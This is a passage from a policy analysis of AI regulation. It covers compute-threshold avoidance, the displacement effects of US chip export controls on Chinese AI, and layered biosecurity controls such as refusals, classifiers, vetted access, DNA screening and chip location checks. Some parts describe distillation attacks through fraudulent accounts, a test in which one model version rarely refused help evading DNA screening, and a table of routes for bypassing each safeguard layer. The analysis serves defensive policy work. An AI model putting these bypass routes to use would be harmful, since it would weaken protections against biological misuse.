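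Training a model across many small sites is less efficient than training it in one place. The copies of the model drift apart between averages, which wastes more work as the number of copies grows. A small site also has too little memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient. In Rahman's simulation, about 2.5 × 10^26 operations spread over thousands of small sites produce a model no better than one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations in one place. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could still pass every existing threshold without a large data centre, at about three times the normal cost for a run of 10^25 operations. The simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 copies of the model, so its results for thousands of sites are very uncertain.

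Spreading a training run over many sites doesn't change its total compute, so the EU and California thresholds still apply, but the run is hard to notice. A limit on each site, such as the 12,000,000 TPP allowance for rented chips, can leave the whole run uncovered. Rahman recommends requiring owners to register clusters above a certain speed or amount of memory.

Training runs that anyone can join raise a separate legal problem. If hundreds of volunteers contributed to a run of 10^26 operations, none of them would have used that much computation alone. California's law also mentions a person who "initiated" the training, but a court would have to decide whether the organiser had "used" the volunteers' chips.

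### Avoidance or ordinary progress?

Developers have commercial reasons to use all of these techniques. Distilled models are cheaper to run, and customers will pay for a model that spends more computing time on a hard problem. Linking distant data centres helps when no single site can get enough electricity. One study that Rahman cites outlines a possible network of 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that developers now get more from a given model by connecting it to tools and a lasting memory, and can compress capable models to fit consumer hardware.

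A shift counts as displacement only if the restriction caused it, and current thresholds give developers little reason to shift capability elsewhere. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million. California's law mostly requires disclosure, with penalties of up to $1 million. A developer would be unlikely to make its model worse, or each answer 1,000 times as expensive, to avoid those requirements. The incentive would be much stronger if crossing the threshold required a licence or was illegal.

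An unusually large number of models just below a threshold would be one sign that developers are avoiding it. This would be hard to spot because many developers keep their training-compute totals secret.

Training-compute thresholds lose coverage as training becomes more efficient, even if nobody tries to avoid them. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then in just over two years a developer could use less than 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. A rule against deliberate avoidance wouldn't prevent this, so lawmakers would have to change the threshold or use a different test.

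### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these gaps. Pistillo and Villalobos see a threshold as a cheap way to pick out models whose capabilities should then be tested. At the end of 2024, only about 20 known models exceeded 10^25 operations, so nearly all developers avoided the cost of testing. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for a first screening but insufficient by themselves.

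Gupta and Reddie argue that computation is a poor measure of danger, because some large models are harmless and some small ones are built for war. They mention a dataset for training a program to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers, a task that needs far fewer than 10^25 operations. Testing can clear a harmless model that crossed the threshold, but nobody will test a dangerous model below it without another reason to do so. The EU Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk on other evidence. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

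### Counting more, lowering the line or regulating companies

The EU and California already count training compute cumulatively, which covers most fine-tuning, as well as enlarged models whose combined training runs pass the threshold. This method doesn't capture the compute saved through reuse or the compute used to generate answers.

A lower threshold would cover more of both. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements that would ban training outright above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest would also regulate training from 10^22 and ban fine-tuning above 10^23. However, lower thresholds bring many more developers under the rules. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 above 10^24, but there were hundreds of models above 10^23.

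Even a threshold of 10^25 is controversial in the United States. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks argued in October 2026 that a draft bill written by Anthropic, which used that figure, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computation gets cheaper, but better algorithms also make models below the threshold more capable. The *FRONTIER Act* requires the regulator to consider both trends but allows it only to raise the threshold.

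Another option is to regulate companies according to their size. The *FRONTIER Act* does this in part, with both tests covering the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, undergo yearly audits |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Give a licensed outside assessor continuing access |

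A spending threshold is harder to avoid than a training-compute threshold. The bill's definition of spending includes fine-tuning, modification and evaluation as well as training, so a company can't leave a tier by moving money among these activities. However, both tiers apply only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so the bill still has the gaps of that compute threshold.

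A law based only on company size would avoid the gaps in training-compute thresholds for the biggest developers, because it would cover them however much extra computation their models use to answer questions. It would miss a start-up that distils a strong model for a few million dollars, and it could miss a volunteer project, which might have no revenue.

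## Have the combined restrictions slowed capability or only redirected it?

Compute thresholds have so far given developers little reason to change what they do, but Chinese companies have responded to American restrictions by smuggling and renting chips, making their own, distilling American models and improving their algorithms. By a rough estimate, they have replaced about 60 per cent of the computing power they lost to the chip controls. Their best models still trail the best American ones by about half a year, so the controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, though by less than the shortage of chips would suggest.

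### Adding up the computing power

ChinaTalk published two estimates in 2026 of the computing power that Chinese companies can use. One counts chips, using sales data and company reports for the legal ones and simulations for the smuggled and rented ones:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
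| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |

The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. (ChinaTalk's other article rounds the same count to 2.7 million.) Just over half of the total comes from renting and smuggling, the two sources hardest for outsiders to measure.

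Chinese developers can probably use rented chips overseas for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because data takes time to travel between countries, but the chips in one data centre exchange results with each other rather than with computers in China. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview with the analyst Chris McGuire.

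The other estimate, from ChinaTalk, starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Answering requests is estimated to take the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Chips in service are busy perhaps 55 per cent of the time, so this requires about 431,000 of them. Training takes another 128,000, bringing the total to 559,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only a fifth of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which implies that it has bought 2.8 million.

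That last step seems to count idle time twice, because the 559,000 already includes idle chips. Averaged over a year, training keeps about 34,000 H100-equivalents running. Adding the 237,000 and dividing by 0.2 gives a total of only 1.4 million. The near-perfect match between ChinaTalk's two estimates is therefore probably a coincidence, and the chip count deserves more weight.

A reader's comment under the chip count cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. If the official figure uses the same format, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

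Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share much lower, at just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That share had fallen over time. Google alone owned about 25 per cent. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents would be 14 per cent of Epoch's world total of roughly 20 million.

Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes. Epoch counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought openly. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors. In ChinaTalk's count, Huawei's chips and the legal imports come to 1.16 million, or just under 6 per cent of the world total. The two counts therefore agree where they overlap, as expected, since ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch. ChinaTalk's count leaves out pending orders for H200s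 and does not subtract chips that have burned out.

### How much did the controls take away?

To work out a displacement rate for all the routes together, suppose again that without the controls Chinese companies would have had a fifth of the world's computing power, or 4 million H100-equivalents. Suppose also that Chinese chipmakers would have produced half of their current output anyway. With the controls and no response, Chinese companies would then have had their legal imports and half of today's domestic chips, about 0.91 million in total. The displacement rate is:

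(2.84 − 0.91) ÷ (4 − 0.91) ≈ 62 per cent

This is slightly too high, because it counts all renting as a response to the controls. The assumption about domestic chips makes little difference, since the rate is 56 per cent if the controls caused none of that production and 67 per cent if they caused all of it.

The guess about what share of the world's computing power Chinese companies would have had without controls matters far more. If it would have been 15 per cent, they have regained 92 per cent of what they lost. If it would have been 30 per cent, they have regained 38 per cent. Uncertainty about the current total matters as much. If the share without controls is kept at one-fifth, ChinaTalk's low figure of 1.8 million gives a rate of 29 per cent, and its high figure of 4.8 million gives more than 100 per cent. The rate could be anywhere from about 30 per cent to nearly 100, with 60 as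 a reasonable central guess. It covers only the quantity of chips, not distillation or better algorithms.

### The gap in months

Analysts usually measure the capability gap by how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale. The US government's testing centre uses a similar method in CAISI (2026) but includes tests that it keeps private. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) applies Epoch's index and a commercial one from Artificial Analysis to Kimi K3. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports results on hacking skill from the UK AI Security Institute.

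| Measure | Models | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, since 2023 | Best Chinese model at each date | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI's tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Hacking skill, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch's index, July 2026 (preliminary) | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

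Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Short programming problems and agent tasks make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and developers can aim their training at skills like these. V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, compared with eight months on CAISI's. On a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On CAISI's private software test, the scores were 44 and 78.

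CAISI's figure of eight months is more believable than DeepSeek's figure of two, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Some caution is still sensible, since CAISI is an American agency assessing a Chinese competitor.

Headlines often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. Percentages like these shrink as both sides approach the top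 of a test, even if the leader is still as many months ahead as before. They also depend on the test, since V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on one and 34 on another.

None of these measures goes back to October 2022, when the chip controls began. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch's index has been American. The gap narrowed in 2026, at least in hacking, where the UK institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found that Kimi K3 got six steps further on average in a simulated network attack than GLM-5.2, which reached step 11. Kimi K3 also beat the best American models at designing web pages, but on Epoch's broader index it only matched American models from around February, so Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstates the evidence.

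The gap is longer when measured forward, from the release of the best current American model to the date when Chinese developers are expected to match it. On the trend that scaling01 fitted in July, they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. This is a forecast, with a range of about 9 to 14 months, but it is more useful than looking back from the Chinese model for estimating how long a lead will last.

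### Why a big shortage of chips makes a small gap in months

If Chinese companies have 2.84 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, everyone else has about six times as much. That sounds like more than a lag of half a year. But the computation used to train notable models has been growing about 4-fold a year, and a plausible rate for algorithmic efficiency is 3-fold, so effective compute grows about 12-fold. At that speed, a follower with a sixth of the leader's computing power arrives where the leader was:

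12 months × ln(6) ÷ ln(12) ≈ 9 months later

The same calculation gives a rough idea of what the controls have cost in time:

| Case | Chinese H100-equivalents | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4 million | 7 |
| Controls and the actual response | 2.84 million | 9 |
| Controls and no response | 0.91 million | 15 |

On these figures, the controls would have set Chinese developers back by eight months, but the developers have made up six of those, leaving a delay of about two months. The delay would be closer to five months if, without the controls, Chinese companies would have had 30 per cent of the world's computing power, and only a week or two if they would have had 15 per cent. The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good methods and put the same share of their chips into their best model, which surely isn't quite true.

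In most measurements, the gap is somewhat shorter than nine months. Distillation probably explains part of the difference. Followers also have an easier task, because the leader's models show them which ideas are worth trying, and some leaders use their computing power less efficiently than followers do. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for xAI's Grok 4, though it marks its Grok 4 figure as speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored 145 on the index, against 147 for Grok 4.

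Published scores can also understate an American lead. They measure how well one copy of a model performs, but not how many copies a company can run or how quickly they respond, which depends on its chips. American developers may also hold back stronger models, and scaling01 thinks their longer safety testing could add another month to the real gap.

### Two routes narrow in November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese developer that lost one route could usually rely more on another. Then American companies' defences against distillation improved, and on 19 November the new licensing rule for rented chips took effect. A week later Reuters reported that both measures were causing trouble for two of China's leading independent developers.

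Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person cited by The Business Times blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. It expects the interval to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would put Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027.

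Less frequent releases would leave Moonshot further behind on average, even if each new model came as close to the American frontier as the last. Suppose every model is five months behind at release and falls further behind until the next one. Moonshot would then be eight months behind on average with a release every six months, and eleven months behind with one a year. China's overall gap would grow by less if another Chinese developer released a strong model in between.

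Both companies were already looking for alternatives. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building on a 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. It has also partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin. The Information reported that Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to the Taiwanese outlet Yam News (2026). People familiar with the company told Reuters that computing power inside China could not fill the gap.

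This evidence is early and thin. The people who spoke to Reuters were anonymous, neither company responded, and a developer that misses a deadline has some reason to blame outsiders. Large models often run late anyway. The rule had been in force for only a week, and existing data-centre operators have until February to get licences, so it can't have caused GLM-5.5 to miss November. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes a complete cutoff, which hasn't happened. Kimi K4 will be a better test. Moonshot's usual schedule would put its release in about January 2027, and a release by then would suggest that Moonshot had found enough substitutes.

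### Three explanations for the gap

People who accept the same figures can still explain them differently.

| Explanation | What it predicts for 2027 |
|---|---|
| The controls work, but slowly | The gap grows, most of all for developers that relied on rented chips |
| The controls mainly speed up substitutes | The gap stays about the same, and companies train leading models on Chinese chips |
| Money and talent explain most of the gap | The gap follows spending, whichever routes are open |

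The controls' effect may be delayed because they have never all applied at once. Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and could rent almost any chip until November 2026. The chips they bought still work. McGuire argues in the CFR interview that China stays six to eight months behind only by using every means available, and that this makes it more dependent on American technology. But a prediction of delayed effects is hard to disprove unless it includes a date, and four years have already passed.

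Huawei's rise supports the substitutes explanation. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Even so, about two-thirds of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count comes from rented, smuggled or legally imported chips, nearly all of them foreign designs. The people close to Moonshot also expect a year between releases, which they probably wouldn't if Chinese chips could readily replace foreign ones.

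Lack of money is a serious rival explanation. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web. If Chinese companies could never have afforded a fifth of the world's chips, the controls had a smaller effect than the 62 per cent calculation assumes. However, the private investment figures exclude state funding and probably much of what large companies spend on their own data centres. The controls may also have discouraged investment, because companies have less reason to raise money for chips they can't buy. A shortage of talent is a less plausible explanation, because China produces 23 per cent of the world's AI publications and 70 per cent of its AI patent filings.

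The French developer Mistral could buy Nvidia's best chips, but its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen3, released about a week earlier, scored 139. The error ranges overlap slightly, and Mistral is much smaller than Alibaba. Still, access to chips is not enough to put a developer at the frontier.

Comparing developers that get computing power in different ways could provide better evidence. Moonshot trains on rented chips abroad, while Z.AI has some Chinese chips of its own, and both face the same defences against distillation. If Moonshot slows down much more than Z.AI after February, the rental rule is the likely reason. If both slow down equally, the distillation defences or a shortage of money would be a better explanation. Outsiders would also need to know how many chips each company rents, which cloud providers don't have to report.

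tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest a further test. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation and the like, and ask what would happen to the gap if American developers slowed down. If most of the recent progress is derived, Chinese developers would soon have less to copy and would slow down too. If most of it is homegrown, they would catch up.

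### Judging the strong and weak theses

The strong displacement thesis, that a restriction only moves capability elsewhere, looks wrong for computing power. The displacement rate could be near 100 per cent only if China has far more chips than the central estimate, or if it would have had hardly more than it has now without the controls. Someone who takes the latter view because Chinese companies lacked money is arguing that the controls took little away, which is a different claim from displacement.

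The strong thesis is better supported when the effect is measured in time. By the rough calculation above, Chinese developers have recovered about three-quarters of the months they would otherwise have lost, and distillation may have raised that share. A remaining delay of two months, or even five, is of almost no use to anyone who wants to keep a particular skill out of reach, but it is a modest gain for a government that wants to stay ahead, and it lasts as long as the controls do.

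Nearly all of this evidence fits the weak thesis that the restricted party regains part of what it lost, at some cost and after a delay. That part is large, probably more than half, but its size depends on which routes are open. If the November rule ended all renting and nothing replaced it, the displacement rate for computing power would fall from 62 per cent to 29 per cent.

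## How can safety controls be layered without leaving gaps?

Chinese developers had several routes to computing power and needed only one, so they regained much of what they had lost. Controls meant to keep a dangerous skill out of reach face the same problem. Adding controls helps a great deal if an attacker has to get past all of them, but much less if the attacker only has to find one open route. In biology, the best plan is probably to assume that some people will gain access to a capable model, and to put a strong barrier at a later step that they would still have to get past.

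### Barriers in a row and routes side by side

Suppose someone who wants to misuse a model has to pass three barriers in turn. Each stops 90 per cent of attempts, whatever happened at the others. The chance of getting through is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that three routes lead to the same model, any one of them is enough, and each is closed with a probability of 90 per cent. The chance of finding at least one open is:

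1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 0.27, or 27 per cent

A fourth barrier in the row would cut the chance of getting past all of them from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. But a new supplier or a newly published model can open a fourth route at any time, and that would raise the chance that at least one route is open from 27 per cent to 34 per cent. If one of the three existing routes had a 99 per cent chance of being closed instead of 90, the 27 per cent would fall only to 20.

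The 0.1 per cent also depends on the barriers failing independently. Suppose all three trust the same identity check, and a false identity defeats every barrier 5 per cent of the time. The chance of getting through is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent

A fourth barrier that relies on the same check would leave this at 5 per cent, while halving the shared weakness would cut it to 2.6 per cent.

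Distillation campaigns have had a weakness of this kind too. The IAPS think-tank memo *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that a single proxy network was behind 20,000 of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found. Shutting it down would have removed five-sixths of the accounts, at least until someone replaced the network.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a barrier, as they did in the Kimi K3 network attacks. An attack with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, unless the barrier reports failed attempts to someone who can stop the next one.

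Most real systems combine routes and barriers. Several routes may lead to a capable model, but anyone using one to make a pathogen still needs physical materials. If 27 per cent of attackers find a model and a later barrier stops 90 per cent of those, 2.7 per cent of all attackers get through. If every route to a model is open, all of them find one and 10 per cent get through.

### Choosing what to restrict

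A restriction works best on an input that has no substitute. High-bandwidth memory is one such input, because Huawei can't make up for missing memory with spare processor parts. Filtering published text about pathogens out of a model's training data works less well, because people can cheaply retrain the model on that text. In biology, controlling DNA is more promising, because a model's answer can't infect anyone until somebody uses it to make an organism.

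When substitutes do exist, governments should restrict them together. The United States restricted chip sales in October 2022 but didn't restrict renting the same chips abroad until November 2026, by which time rented chips were perhaps a third of China's computing power. IAPS likewise wants the government to penalise distillation alongside the chip controls. It proposes, among other things, using a 2022 law on trade-secret theft. That law also covers people who give the thieves material support, so it might reach the proxy services. IAPS admits that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation.

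Once people have downloaded a capable open-weight model, closing the other routes does little to stop anyone who can run it.

### Making barriers fail for different reasons

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, examined the model's trained refusals and its classifiers separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version with its biology classifiers switched off, which rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. Earlier models had refused in the same test, and every version of Astra with the full safeguards also refused.

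A test of the complete product would therefore have missed that one of its two layers was almost absent for this kind of request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. Testing each layer separately takes more work, but otherwise a developer can't tell whether both layers work.

If the safeguards on an AI model fail, later barriers can also become weaker. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, warns that people could use biological AI tools to evade the screening of DNA orders. Google DeepMind has developed a possible remedy, SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated protein designs without stopping the proteins from working. It is still a proof of concept, and it wouldn't help against someone using a design tool that adds no watermark.

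### Watching the routes that stay open

A regulator that can't close a route can still measure how much people use it. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and company registers to trace three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China: purchases by universities, shipments through South-East Asia, and a chip importer with $4.6 billion of imports and a complicated ownership structure. This didn't require access to smugglers' computers. The records show past trade, though, so a new route can operate for months before it appears in them.

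Measurement needs to start before a restriction takes effect. If BIS had known how much computing power Chinese companies rented in October 2026, it could now see whether the November rule reduced the total or moved it to other providers.

Safeguards also change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same biology questions on different days, and that SecureBio now repeats its tests regularly.

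### Supervised access

Biologists and security researchers often need the skills that a safeguard blocks. As Gomes argues, a supervised legal route keeps more of them under oversight, though not those who want to avoid it.

This also makes the remaining unsupervised users easier to investigate. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a blocked skill, and five of them are malicious. If 900 of the honest ones accept supervision, 95 honest and five malicious users remain unsupervised. An investigator then has 100 people to check instead of 1,000, and the malicious share has risen from 0.5 to 5 per cent.

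Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three levels of access with fewer blocks for vetted security professionals. Sorting users in advance might also have let Anthropic keep serving Americans under the June 2026 order.

SecureBio divides biology topics into three groups. It would restrict the narrow set that could lead to catastrophe, open risky but useful research topics to verified researchers, and let everyone ask about the rest. OpenAI offers a separate biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted developers and US government partners, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

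Vetting is the weak point, because anyone with a stolen or borrowed account gets past several barriers at once. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' risk assessments cover vetted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases. These programmes seem to need closer assessment than ordinary releases, since vetted users get the versions with the fewest safeguards.

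### Screening DNA orders

Biologists who need a particular DNA sequence usually order it online from a company that makes it, though some laboratories make their own with a benchtop synthesiser. Screening checks who the customer is and compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. Because screening happens after any use of an AI model, it can work whichever model the customer used.

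On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a weaker 2024 framework for DNA screening with a policy that includes penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements. Life scientists with federal funding may buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and use NIST-tested software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. They must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

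Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other gaps that biosecurity experts have found. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split an order between suppliers so that none of them recognises it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, and that there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch. Synthetic DNA therefore has substitutes, though it is harder to replace than text.

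The foundation Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030, which Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would fail with a probability of:

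0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72 per cent

Someone who tried five suppliers would then have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one that filled the order. But the first attempt would trigger an alarm 72 per cent of the time, so reporting matters as much as blocking. Another target is to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, because an attacker who already knew one could skip the other four.

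### A worked design for a biology model

The following design combines the controls for a developer whose model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous pathogen. Every layer can be bypassed, usually by a different route for a small group than for a state.

| Layer | Route left for a small group | Route left for a state |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the most dangerous training data | Retrain a model on public data, or find an unfiltered one | Use data from its own laboratories |
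| Keep the weights secret | Wait for an open model with the same skill | Steal the weights or train its own model |
| Block dangerous requests and monitor accounts | Pass as a harmless user | Use its own model |
| Limit the full version to vetted researchers | Misuse a vetted person's account | Recruit someone at a vetted institution |
| Control chips and check cloud customers | Use the few chips that a small project needs | Smuggle, rent or make chips, with some delay |
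| Screen DNA orders | Find a supplier or an older machine outside the rules | Make its own DNA |
| Detect and treat outbreaks | Cause harm before the response takes effect | The same, perhaps on a larger scale |

Some made-up probabilities show where extra effort would help most against a small group. Suppose the group can't get past the hosted model's safeguards with a probability of 95 per cent, can't misuse a vetted account with a probability of 95 per cent, and can't find a good enough open model with a probability of 90 per cent. The chance that at least one of these routes is open is:

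1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19, or 19 per cent

If each group tries once to buy DNA, and 28 per cent of such orders succeed, about 5 per cent of groups get both the model and the DNA. Once an equally capable open model exists, every group can get a model, and the share that gets both rises to 28 per cent.

Better screening can lower that 28 per cent, but tightening the developer's own safeguards can't. If suppliers blocked 95 per cent of dangerous orders instead of 72, the combined figure would be about 1 per cent without the open model and 5 per cent with it. The need for laboratory skill lowers all these figures, though a good model may make up for some of the skill the group lacks.

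Very little of this applies to a state, which can have its own model, DNA and scientists. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence and draws the same distinction. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state programme. The last row of the table and the ability to prove who was responsible therefore matter more against states. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives attribution its own chapter alongside detection and response. An attack is less attractive if the victim can contain it quickly and trace it to its source.

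Layered controls against cyberattacks would have a weaker final barrier, because a hacker doesn't need to order anything from a supplier. The closest equivalents to supplier checks are software patches and intrusion detection. Defenders therefore benefit greatly from having a new model's capabilities before attackers do.

### Location checks and hardware attestation

Several proposals would build controls into the chips themselves. In export enforcement, the simplest job is to find out where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key and sends it back. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

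greatest possible distance in kilometres = 300 × milliseconds for the round trip ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. This holds as long as the key stays inside the chip. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can also cause a delay.

Hardware attestation goes further. The chip signs a statement about the software it is running, so an inspector can check a developer's claim without seeing the model. Ansari rates how close each mechanism is to being usable:

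| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Confirms which chips are at a site | Available now |
| Timed replies | Limit where a chip can be | Near-term |
| Attestation | Confirms what software a chip is running | Needs research to withstand a hostile government |
| On-chip metering | Counts a chip's operations | Needs research |
| Remote disabling | Slows or stops a chip without a valid licence | Needs research, and politically speculative |

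Timed replies look cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers, and H100s already have security hardware that could sign the replies. Attestation is further off because the current version doesn't cover jobs that use several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands. On-chip metering could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread. Even if work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's study appeared, metering might not be in wide use until 2034.

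*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who compared five ways to check a chip's location. Only physical inspections and timed replies were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. Feldgoise still says timed replies have serious limitations, and would use inspections to follow up suspicious results.

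The proposed *Chip Security Act* would give the Commerce Department one year from passage to require location checks that can reveal whether an exported AI chip has gone somewhere forbidden. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" site audits could satisfy the House committee's text. Audits should be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows when one is coming can move chips beforehand.

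The chip industry's trade association has called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. But Nvidia already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and CSET's findings also suggest that feasibility isn't the main obstacle. In mid-November Congress was considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence act.

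A chip's location reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to relying on location alone. Location checks would help against smuggling but not renting, so they complement customer checks.

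These mechanisms would do little to restrain small groups. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a tamper-resistant processor that would enforce rules on AI chips. They accept that malicious people could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models. Removing an open model's refusals takes hardly any computing power, so hardware controls are better suited to large training runs than to this kind of misuse.

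### Costs, power and surveillance

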